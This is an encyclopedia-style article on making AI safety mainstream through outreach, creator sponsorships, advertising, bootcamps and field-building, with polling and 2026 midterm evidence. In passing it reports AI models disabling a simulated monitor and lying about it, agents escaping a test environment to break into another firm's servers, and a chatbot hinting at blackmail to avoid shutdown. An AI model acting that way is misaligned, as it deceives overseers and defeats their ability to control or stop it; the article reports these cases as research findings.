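# Efforts to make AI safety mainstream: public outreach, Wikipedia editing and field-building among non-specialists

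## What does it mean to make AI safety mainstream?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. For most of the field's history, the people who worried about the gravest harms were researchers, donors and officials, many of whom were wary of mass publicity. Since 2023, and most visibly in 2025 and 2026, organisations in the field have bought advertisements, paid video makers, trained journalists and written encyclopedia articles to reach everyone else. This is usually called making AI safety mainstream, but "mainstream" covers at least four goals, and a campaign can achieve one without advancing the others.

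### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, such as fraud; malfunctions; and systemic effects, such as lost jobs. In one experiment it describes, researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. AI safety work includes both running that test and drafting a law that requires companies to run it.

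Journalists often use the term more narrowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* uses "AI safety" for a cause, and for a community around San Francisco, concerned that superintelligent AI (a system far more capable than any person) might wipe out humankind. The two usages cause a lot of confusion. For example, a voter who wants rules for AI in hiring supports AI safety in the broad sense but may find talk of extinction absurd.

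An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples would be an engineered plague that killed everyone or a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A chatbot that gives a patient fatal medical advice would not be an example, because the harm doesn't threaten humanity as a whole.

**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, a system might copy itself onto rented servers and keep running after its owners try to shut it down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares existing definitions and finds no common one. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors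 Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that humans be losing the ability to *reliably* direct, modify or shut down a model.

The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours recounts in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that in the summer of 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into a different firm's servers, which nobody had instructed them to do. The episode arguably meets the European definition, since OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably, but it does not obviously meet Bengio's. Experts disagree about whether the severe version could ever happen. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think human extinction is plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous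 behaviour in time.

**Public outreach** is communication about AI risk aimed at people who do not work on it. For example, ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow. Noah Wilson's essay *Effective AI Outreach* defines outreach broadly to include storytelling, work with the media, correcting misconceptions and "cultural interventions", so a song contest can also count.

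**Field-building** is work that enlarges a field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people, rather than doing its research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs in the field. The guide lists podcasts and explanatory videos under field-building because they are often a person's first encounter with the subject. A video can therefore be both outreach and field-building. Outreach succeeds if it shifts many people a little, whereas a course succeeds if a few of its students change careers.

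### Four senses of "mainstream"

A concern about AI can be mainstream in any of these senses:

1. Most people have heard of it.
2. Most people agree with it.
3. Most people rank it high among the issues they care about, which pollsters call salience.
4. Enough people act on it, by writing to a legislator, voting, giving money, protesting or changing jobs.

The four diverged in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Three American networks interviewed him, and the celebrity site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. If being mainstream means that people have heard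 of the worry, that week brought AI safety much closer to it, although a view means only that the post appeared on a screen.

Agreement was also high. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, relays figures from the pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. However, "somewhat likely" and "could" make the statement easy to accept, and poll results depend heavily on which claim people are asked about. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly, though someone may give the first answer because they are worried about jobs rather than extinction. People can also believe in the danger and remain optimistic about the technology.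 Wilson quotes the research group Rethink Priorities as finding that American adults saw a non-negligible chance of extinction within 50 years and still expected AI to do more good than harm.

AI's salience lagged well behind. Shor ranked it 22nd out of 39 issues that matter to voters, about level with crime, even after a week in which its salience had risen as much as in the whole year before. A separate ranking, easily confused with Shor's, compares existential risk with other worries about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, conducted it and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public placed existential risk last, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. A campaign could thus raise AI's rank among national issues while extinction remained the public's lowest-ranked worry about AI.

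By November Wiblin judged that AI had not been a top-three issue in the American midterm elections but was "maybe the fourth or fifth" driver of the vote against the governing party. This is one commentator's estimate, not a measurement. It need not contradict Shor's figure, since an issue can affect votes without voters naming it as a priority, and opinion could have shifted in the intervening two months.

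Action is the hardest of the four to find. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, argues that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. Both organisations work in persuasion and have some interest in concluding that the message needs redesigning, but 80,000 Hours, which wants people to speak plainly about extinction, reports much the same gap. It writes that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully and that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

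Campaigners want governments as well as citizens to act, and public action does not guarantee government action. In the week when Coxon was being widely discussed, the House of Representatives began a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI said AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year. Even the Congress elected in November would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, which Wiblin considers hard to achieve at present levels of concern.

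Reaching a large audience is a different goal from changing what people believe or do. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a film about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot that faced shutdown hinted at blackmail. The film flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he justified by a detail deep in the research paper, and by his account the film drew 10 million views. The film succeeded in reaching people, but its view count doesn't measure what they believed or did afterwards.

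The four senses also need not come in order, because action sometimes happens with hardly any public awareness. Britain set up a government institute to test AI models when few of its voters had any view on the matter. According to Mowshowitz, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, persuaded the American congressman Greg Casar directly. Persuading one member of Congress may matter as much as persuading a great many other readers, and for a long time the field's donors reasoned in roughly this way.

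### From elites to creators

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among the most influential. The money paid for research and for training people who then took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the American government. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full time on the most serious AI risks in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025.

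OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months a technology that had interested specialists was in wide public use. Public warnings followed in 2023. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence, signed by many prominent scientists, that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Public attention was now widespread, but most of it came from ChatGPT and from statements by prominent people. The field itself had spent little on public outreach.

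That changed in 2025 and 2026. Jeffrey Ladish is a convenient example of the turn. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control; a couple of years later he concluded that such research was plentiful and that the field now lacked people who could explain it. Others came to the same view:

- The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, opened a fund for online creators. Its call for applications invites explainer videos, daily news accounts and podcasts, and requires creators to disclose the institute's support. In February 2026 The National (2026) reported on the institute's advertising campaign for AI regulation, which the organisers described as "pro-human".
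- The Frame Fellowship supported a dozen or so experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.
- In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety backed a campaign in which creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers called for an international slowdown of AI development.

By the end of that month, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) described the subject as one that AI circles had discussed for years but that had only recently reached the public and policymakers. It attributed the change to the hack by OpenAI's agents, Coxon's resignation and alarming estimates from other insiders. None of these was an outreach campaign, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting outreach for the change.

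### Who wants what from the public

*Research nonprofits* such as Palisade Research and the Center for AI Safety want people to understand their findings and, increasingly, to act on them. The Center still runs workshops, competitions and fellowships for researchers, but it announced its projects with creators, musicians and Hollywood as a way to increase public pressure for regulation.

*Campaign groups* need many supporters and a demand. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, wants a global treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI systems. The Future of Life Institute has sought support from across the political spectrum, and both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders support its declaration of policy priorities. The Inquirer points out that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's worst fears.

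*Training organisations* want a lot from a small number of people. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez asks listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to leave their careers for AI safety. She says that she used to hedge when people asked her about this and no longer will. Her organisation asks less of those who cannot switch, suggesting that they talk candidly to friends, speak up on social media and write to their representatives.

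*Volunteers* ask others to join them. Marketplace met one protest organiser who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI and was planning actions at the Capitol in Washington. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that such groups have received very little money compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded one of these groups, so is hardly neutral, but the decade of spending on elite institutions makes the claim easy to believe.

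Creators differ somewhat from these other groups because they spread the message in return for a fee or a fellowship and do not always believe it. Hank Green, a co-creator of SciShow, made the paid episode with ControlAI but told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

*AI companies* want different things from the public, sometimes within the same firm. Super PACs (American political funds that may spend without limit) backed by Meta, OpenAI and others call the AI safety community "doomers" and try to minimise restrictions on the industry, so they need voters who are not very alarmed. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. Its opponents reply that the rules it supports would benefit Anthropic. The heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing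 the development of the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours now advises its readers to mention these endorsements to their representatives to show that the idea is not fringe.

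## Why do organisations want the public to care about AI risk?

Organisations that work on AI safety hold at least four theories about what public concern could achieve, often several at once. Campaigners call the steps by which an activity is meant to lead to its goal a **theory of change**. For example, advising people to write to their representatives makes sense only if letters can lead to laws. The organisations also have to answer colleagues who think publicity will backfire, which was a common view in the field until recently.

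### Political pressure

In the version that 80,000 Hours gives, the steps are roughly these:

1. People who already worry about AI come to rank it among the issues they care about most.
2. Politicians notice, and fear that voters will blame them if something goes wrong.
3. To protect themselves, they pass rules that they would otherwise have left alone.

80,000 Hours argued in late 2026 that most people are already concerned about AI risk, but that the issue needs to matter more to them and governments need to know that voters care. It also argued that politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, so a constituent's letter both signals concern and removes the excuse that nobody warned them. In surveys of congressional staff that 80,000 Hours cites, over 90% said that a visit or a personalised email would help to sway an undecided member. These are staff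 opinions, which are weaker evidence than a record of votes that letters changed.

80,000 Hours thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty if it wanted to, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and a handful of factories make the machines. But 80,000 Hours also thinks AI risk would first have to become one of the country's top two or three priorities.

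BlueDot Impact had reached a similar conclusion in mid-2025, after interviewing about 30 people who work on AI safety, mainly in Britain, at organisations ranging from think tanks to grassroots campaigns. Almost every organisation wanted more public-facing advocacy, which BlueDot takes to include public education and policy writing as well as protest. Most British people were worried about AI, but far fewer considered it a priority, so politicians had little incentive to act. Although the interviews are good evidence of what the field believed it lacked, they are weak evidence that advocacy works, since people in AI safety were judging the value of more work on AI safety.

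The interviewees disagreed about what to do with public support. The British government was then planning a comprehensive AI bill, which some saw as a rare opportunity. Others thought that forcing a bill through might waste political capital, or lose the government's AI Security Institute its privileged access to companies' models. Most agreed that public support would help even without a specific demand, and some warned against mobilising people behind narrow policies without thinking through what those policies would mean for the field. But one interviewee said that when groups make incompatible demands, the government feels that civil society can't agree on what it wants, which makes it easier to do nothing.

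The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave the theory a partial test. Public First, a group that takes money from Anthropic and favours regulation, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its opponent, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races, but many of its candidates held safe seats, so neither tally is much evidence of what voters want. A more interesting case is Byron Donalds in Florida, who came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose, even though the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told reporters that members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. Donalds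 behaved as the theory predicts, but he is one politician, and Jacquez is not neutral.

Whether AI was salient in that election depends on what voters were asked. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found AI last, at 1%, among the issues that drove people's votes. In an exit poll in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The pollster probably made people choose between issues, while voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major. Politicians who fear blame may respond to either figure, but the 1% suggests that AI was still a long way from the top three.

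Getting from frightened politicians to useful rules looks like the weakest step in the argument. NDTV Profit points out that a federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill far more easily than advocates can pass one. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. It gives the best odds to bills on children's online safety and on chip exports. Neither kind of bill would help much if a company lost control of its own model.

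This is close to what Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears from a popular movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that a movement which tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk, and that the demands which rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. The midterm campaign partly supports his view. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the concerns that candidates of both parties ran on. *From catastrophic to concrete* presents these everyday concerns as the route to stronger rules, because they raise AI's salience and create "policy demand". Which view is right depends on whether demand for one kind of AI rule spreads to others. One sign that it can is that House Democratic committee leaders have asked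 five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, including cases where a model acts against its makers' intentions. But that request followed a summer of alarming incidents, so everyday concerns may have had little to do with it.

Organisations may also appeal to the public as an indirect way of reaching legislators. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist and that governments fail to enforce them because the people who shape AI policy mostly don't believe in the problem. If so, advocates could talk to those people directly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three at ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. The essay still defends public pressure, arguing that parliamentarians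 who agree need a reason to spend effort on the issue, but it recommends a different message for the public.

### Recruitment

80,000 Hours and BlueDot also see public outreach as a way to recruit. They expect a few people in a large audience to become researchers, officials or donors, each of whom may matter more than thousands of mildly worried viewers. A campaign can therefore succeed even if nearly everyone ignores it. 80,000 Hours asks people who can't change jobs to speak up partly because someone who hears them might change jobs.

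John Sherman, for example, had worked in television and video production for decades when he came across a 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that explains the danger to people without a technical background.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. According to a job notice that appears with 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), over a million people visit the organisation's site each year, and thousands have changed careers because of its work. Suppose that "thousands" means five thousand. Even against a single year's visitors that would be half a percent, and the true share is lower because the career changes built up over many years. The organisation is also judging its own influence, and some of those people would have moved anyway.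 Moreover, visitors to a careers site have usually gone looking for advice about careers, whereas someone who meets a video about AI between two others has not. The weak link is therefore the long gap between watching something and doing something costly about it. (Training courses try to bridge it.)

The demand for recruits seems real. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at the funder Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that many organisations the field needs could get funding but have no one to start them. But he was describing a shortage of founders, who are rare in any audience. A campaign that brings in ten times as many applications without a similar increase in good ones may even make work harder for the few people who can tell which are good.

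### Social permission

Many people may worry about AI but keep quiet because they expect to sound odd. In an office of ten, for example, one person might voice the worry unprompted, a second only after one colleague has, a third only after two have, and so on. Once the first person speaks, all ten eventually do. But if the second person is off sick, the third never hears two colleagues voice the worry, so only the first person speaks and the others seem unconcerned, even though everyone is worried.

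Much of what 80,000 Hours asks of ordinary readers is based on the theory that people learn which views are reasonable from smart people they trust, so it suggests that readers explain their worries in a group chat whose members trust their judgment. 80,000 Hours also claims that somebody is paying for automated accounts on Twitter/X to make opposition to AI rules look like the majority view, and it wants real people to correct that impression. It does not know who is paying, and its evidence is what its writer sees when he posts.

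Politicians also need to feel able to speak up, which is easier when someone else has done so first. On the day after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reposted her call the next day with the word "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

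80,000 Hours says that a "huge cascading shift" in attitudes has already happened. Attitudes did shift, but a cascade is hard to distinguish from many people reacting to the same news. If people in an office start talking about AI the week after a major hack, they may be copying each other or reading the same headlines. Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, credits the hack by OpenAI's agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation with doing more than anything else to build support in Congress. Coxon's post fits both explanations, since it was news and also showed other insiders that they could say such things. The theory is also limited because permission to speak only leads people to voice concern they already have, and doesn't persuade someone who has heard the argument and thinks it wrong.

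### A better first account

People will hear about AI risk from films, news reports and political advertisements whatever the field does. According to the last of the four theories, they should therefore hear an accurate version, preferably early.

Wilson makes an educational case for outreach. In *Effective AI Outreach* he concludes from many conversations with friends and family that sceptics mostly misunderstand the risks rather than reject them. He often heard that AI is only a machine and has no desires. He found it effective to explain that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown, whether or not it feels anything. Alex McCoy, who works for the political advocacy group Humans First, makes a more political case. He told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the groups that take part will shape what it passes. On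 this view, staying silent leaves the explaining to industry lobbyists and the angriest politicians.

Accuracy does not help a message get attention. Drew Spartz's film about a chatbot attracted its audience only after he put "murder" in the title. An accurate account would also have to include experts' disagreement about extinction, which campaign groups have little reason to emphasise. And people can understand a danger without wanting to do anything about it. BlueDot's interviewees complained that people in AI safety talk almost entirely about what they want to avoid, which leaves listeners feeling helpless, while those who want faster development can talk about winning a race against China. In Wilson's pilot study, 79% of 100 participants reported more concern after about three minutes, but the study had no control group and did not check whether the concern lasted.

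### The case for caution

For years the field explained itself in long blog posts and closed meetings, partly because a bad explanation may be hard to undo. Someone who first hears about AI risk as an alarmist prophecy may dismiss it as nonsense and never reconsider. Leicht thinks the field's strongest assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

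Episodes of this kind have occurred. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down. Then in April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack.

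Advocates reply that most people have had some impression of AI and its dangers since ChatGPT, so a campaign now replaces an existing account rather than providing the first. This reply rests mainly on argument, but a little evidence supports it. Nearly seven months after the attack, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, so the attack evidently didn't win the public over to the industry. The poll doesn't show what voters thought of the campaigners. On violence, Transformer points out that climate activists described existential stakes for decades without causing the attacks one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It adds that political organising gives angry people something better to do, which is plausible but speculative.

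A second reason for caution is that attention to AI's power may draw money and talent into building it faster. There is historical evidence for this concern. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the fear of extinction from specialist blogs to the New York Times bestseller list, and according to Transformer it partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Readers who accept that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to build it before somebody less careful does. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing group METR, said by analogy that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

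The best reply is that publicity is less likely to speed up the race in 2026 than it was in 2014. AI companies already know what they are building and spend tens of billions of dollars on it, so one more worried viewer adds almost nothing. Bostrom's readers also included people who could start a laboratory, which ordinary voters can't do. If this is right, the objection applies more to the quiet persuasion of elites, which cautious people used to prefer, than to a mass campaign. However, nobody has measured the effect in either case. The reply is also weaker for governments, because an official who becomes convinced that superintelligence would be decisive may want his own country to have it first. Donald Trump has presumably heard a good deal about the dangers, but he wrote after the midterms that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

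The remaining worry is that one party adopts the issue and the other then rejects it, which matters a great deal because few bills can pass the Senate without votes from both parties. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described fears of unchecked AI as not tied to one party. By the following autumn, opposition to data centres leaned Democratic. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 48% of those who opposed data centres in their communities planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link held after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. A single survey can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, but many Democrats campaigned against them while Trump championed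 them, and issues usually become partisan in this way.

Of the worries raised by the cautious, the one about a single party capturing the issue has the most evidence against it. In the same survey, 52% of Republicans also opposed data centres, and many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted construction by election day. According to figures Wiblin cites, almost 80% of Republicans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, have led the push to act. Crowell & Moring see support emerging from both parties for compulsory kill switches and even for bans on superintelligence. Neither party has captured the issue so far, but one still might, and much of this evidence concerns electricity and water rather than loss of control.

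### Do the climate and nuclear campaigns support outreach?

Advocates often cite historical precedents. Wilson argues that mass movements forced governments to act on nuclear weapons and climate change. He credits the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Nuclear Freeze movement with creating the pressure behind the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the 1987 treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles. He also credits Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion with making the Paris Agreement of 2015 politically possible.

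The climate movements Wilson gives as examples, Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion, cannot have helped bring about the 2015 Paris Agreement, because both began in 2018. An older climate movement did exist and may have helped.

The nuclear protests did precede the treaties, but other events came in between. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament started in the late 1950s, and the Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers a year before they signed the test ban. The Freeze movement peaked in the early 1980s, and Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow two years before the missile treaty. A fair test would also count failures, such as the enormous protests that did not stop NATO from starting to deploy new missiles in Western Europe in 1983. The treaty that removed those missiles came only after the Soviet leadership had changed. It is reasonable to think that protest made leaders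 more willing to use such opportunities, but the dates alone can't establish it.

Public pressure seems to have worked best on the harm that people could feel. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, whose fallout was turning up in children's milk. But it allowed tests underground, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. In the same way, a campaign about chatbots and children could succeed without leading to the limits on superintelligence that some campaigners hope for.

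*The sorry state of AI x risk advocacy* uses the climate comparison more carefully, as a source of failures to study as well as methods to copy. The obvious failure is that climate change became a partisan issue. In the late 1990s American Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun, so their present agreement about AI may not last. Opponents of publicity sometimes point out that the Obama administration cut mercury pollution from power plants with little public attention, but achieved much less on carbon dioxide, which was widely debated. The natural reply is that carbon dioxide was controversial because of the cost of cutting it. Mercury filters affect a limited number of plants, whereas cutting carbon dioxide affects nearly every business and household, and would have been controversial even without public campaigns.

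AI is a difficult case for both sides of that argument. A rule on the most advanced systems would bind only a few companies, as with mercury, so officials could in principle write it with little public attention. But those companies have a lot to lose and are already spending tens of millions of dollars on elections. A rule written that way would have few defenders when the companies fought it.

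## How do campaigns reach people who never looked for the subject?

To reach people who have never thought about AI risk, campaigners have to bring it up in something those people already watch or read. They can pay a video maker with an existing following, buy advertising time, publish a book that gets its authors interviewed, or persuade celebrities to sign a public statement. These methods differ mainly in who pays, who chooses the words and what the audience has to do next.

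### Sponsoring creators

ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying outside creators than through its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the group's channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an outside creator drew 1.6 million, and a SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

The gap probably comes from the channels' existing audiences and has little to do with the quality of the videos. YouTube's software recommends a video mainly to people who have watched similar ones, and spreads it further if they click and keep watching, so it has almost no basis for recommending a channel with few regular viewers. SciShow has a large regular audience, many of whom will watch Hank Green on almost any scientific subject and trust him to have checked the facts. People who find ControlAI's channel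 have probably heard of ControlAI already, so some of those 8,000 views must have come from people who were already persuaded.

The drawback is that most of SciShow's viewers would have watched that episode whatever it was about, and the next one will be about something else. ControlAI therefore has to get them to do something before they leave. Its web page *Mail your Congress Members* uses a visitor's address to generate a letter, which the group prints and posts to the visitor's representatives. ControlAI claims that over 15,000 people have contacted their representatives. Even if all of them came from the two paid videos, that would be less than 0.5% of the views. But 15,000 Americans spread evenly over the country would still mean about 34 letters for each member of the House, which an office might notice if they arrived together.

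The Future of Life Institute pays for channels as well as single episodes. It has funded 30 projects since it opened its fund for creators, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. One recipient is the YouTube channel Siliconversations, according to *What’s going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, a list of people and groups who make videos on the subject. The list also includes Explainable AI, a go-between that has matched creators with papers from the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. A grant probably gives the funder less control than a sponsorship, because a creator can publish many videos before the grant comes up for renewal.

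AI safety groups have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on using AI on TikTok. Campaigns can reach people through politicians too. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI.

### Training creators

A training programme may produce someone who makes videos for years, whereas a sponsorship pays for only one. The Frame Fellowship took people who already had followers but mostly didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. At the closing event in Berkeley, panellists advised them to look for stories in research papers, including those from the companies they wanted regulated. Ladish told them to drop the jargon, since "mesa-optimizers" (AI systems that acquire goals of their own in training) means nothing to most people. He had practised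 on strangers in bars and airports, and found that they wanted to hear more when he told them he thought everyone might die.

One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok about AI and work. She says her audience is about 70% women and includes viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora, who might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety. People in San Francisco would have trouble reaching these viewers directly.

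Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, was much looser. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes how nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free at Lighthaven, a converted hotel where people who worry about AI gather. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and organisers sent home anyone who missed the midnight deadline. If nobody had missed it, the month would have produced up to about 1,800 videos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, paid part of the cost.

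Fellows' videos didn't have to be about AI. The rules excluded only content that was needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed", and the organisers put a lot of effort into convincing fellows that they could post silly things. Ronny Fernandez, who ran the bootcamp with the writer Aella, said that a programme like this becomes an "indoctrination camp" by accident unless its organisers work hard to prevent it. The organisers also had a strategic reason for allowing other subjects. A creator whose followers like her jokes can later mention AI to people who trust her, while one who posts only about extinction will mostly attract people already interested in it.

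The organisers also hoped to build a network of celebrities they could call on in an emergency. This plan is hard to test because it depends on some of the fellows becoming famous, staying friendly, agreeing that an emergency has come and having followers who listen. Tyler Alterman, a fellow who used to work full time in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), was asked about the possibility of Ariana Grande taking up the cause. He said she would alienate many of her fans.

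The bootcamp was partly a response to a complaint about who speaks for AI safety. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, told a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys", and thinks AI safety advocates look too much like the industry they criticise. Fellows with face paint and green hair don't look like that industry, but an organisation that entrusts its public image to 60 strangers should expect some unwelcome surprises. At one evening party in the same house, guests queued to be waterboarded for fun, and Fernandez said the organisers learned of it only afterwards.

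### Advertisements

An advertiser controls every word and can reach people who would never click on a video about AI. The price is high. The Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on Protect What's Human, its American campaign of February 2026. In the same month Anthropic bought time during the Super Bowl, where PC Gamer's *Did they hit a nerve?* puts the cost at up to $10 million for 30 seconds. At that rate the institute's entire budget would not have bought one slot. (Anthropic used its slots to mock OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT, not to warn anyone about AI.)

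Combs's *'Protect what's human'* describes two 60-second films from the institute, neither of which is about extinction. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and says machines can't raise children. In the other, a narrator says the hands that built America must build what comes next. The closing text is a call to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, took a prominent role in the campaign.

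The institute had spoken publicly about the larger danger a few months earlier, when it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. It most likely chose its subject here because the audience already cared about it. The Seismic Foundation had found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, and Combs traces American anxiety partly to the fear of losing jobs. Parents and workers can also agree that someone should regulate today's AI without first accepting a long argument about future systems.

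The other advantage is that groups can become allies without taking a view on whether AI will kill everyone. A teachers' union, for example, can join to defend the role of teachers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of policy demands whose signatories include the institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, also has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies.

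### Books and films

With a book, readers pay to hear the argument, instead of the campaign paying to reach them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they could make their case at full length without a sponsor or presenter softening it. Few people who had never thought about the subject would buy a book with that title on impulse, so much of a book's wider reach comes from the interviews and reviews that follow it. Hank Green, for example, interviewed one of the two writers on his personal channel without sponsorship, in a series that also included critics of the AI companies' hype.

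Campaigners who write a book control its text but not what readers do with it. A blog in the name of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home contained posts about the book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for the attack. One reader is poor evidence of a book's effect, but his case gave the campaigners' opponents something to cite.

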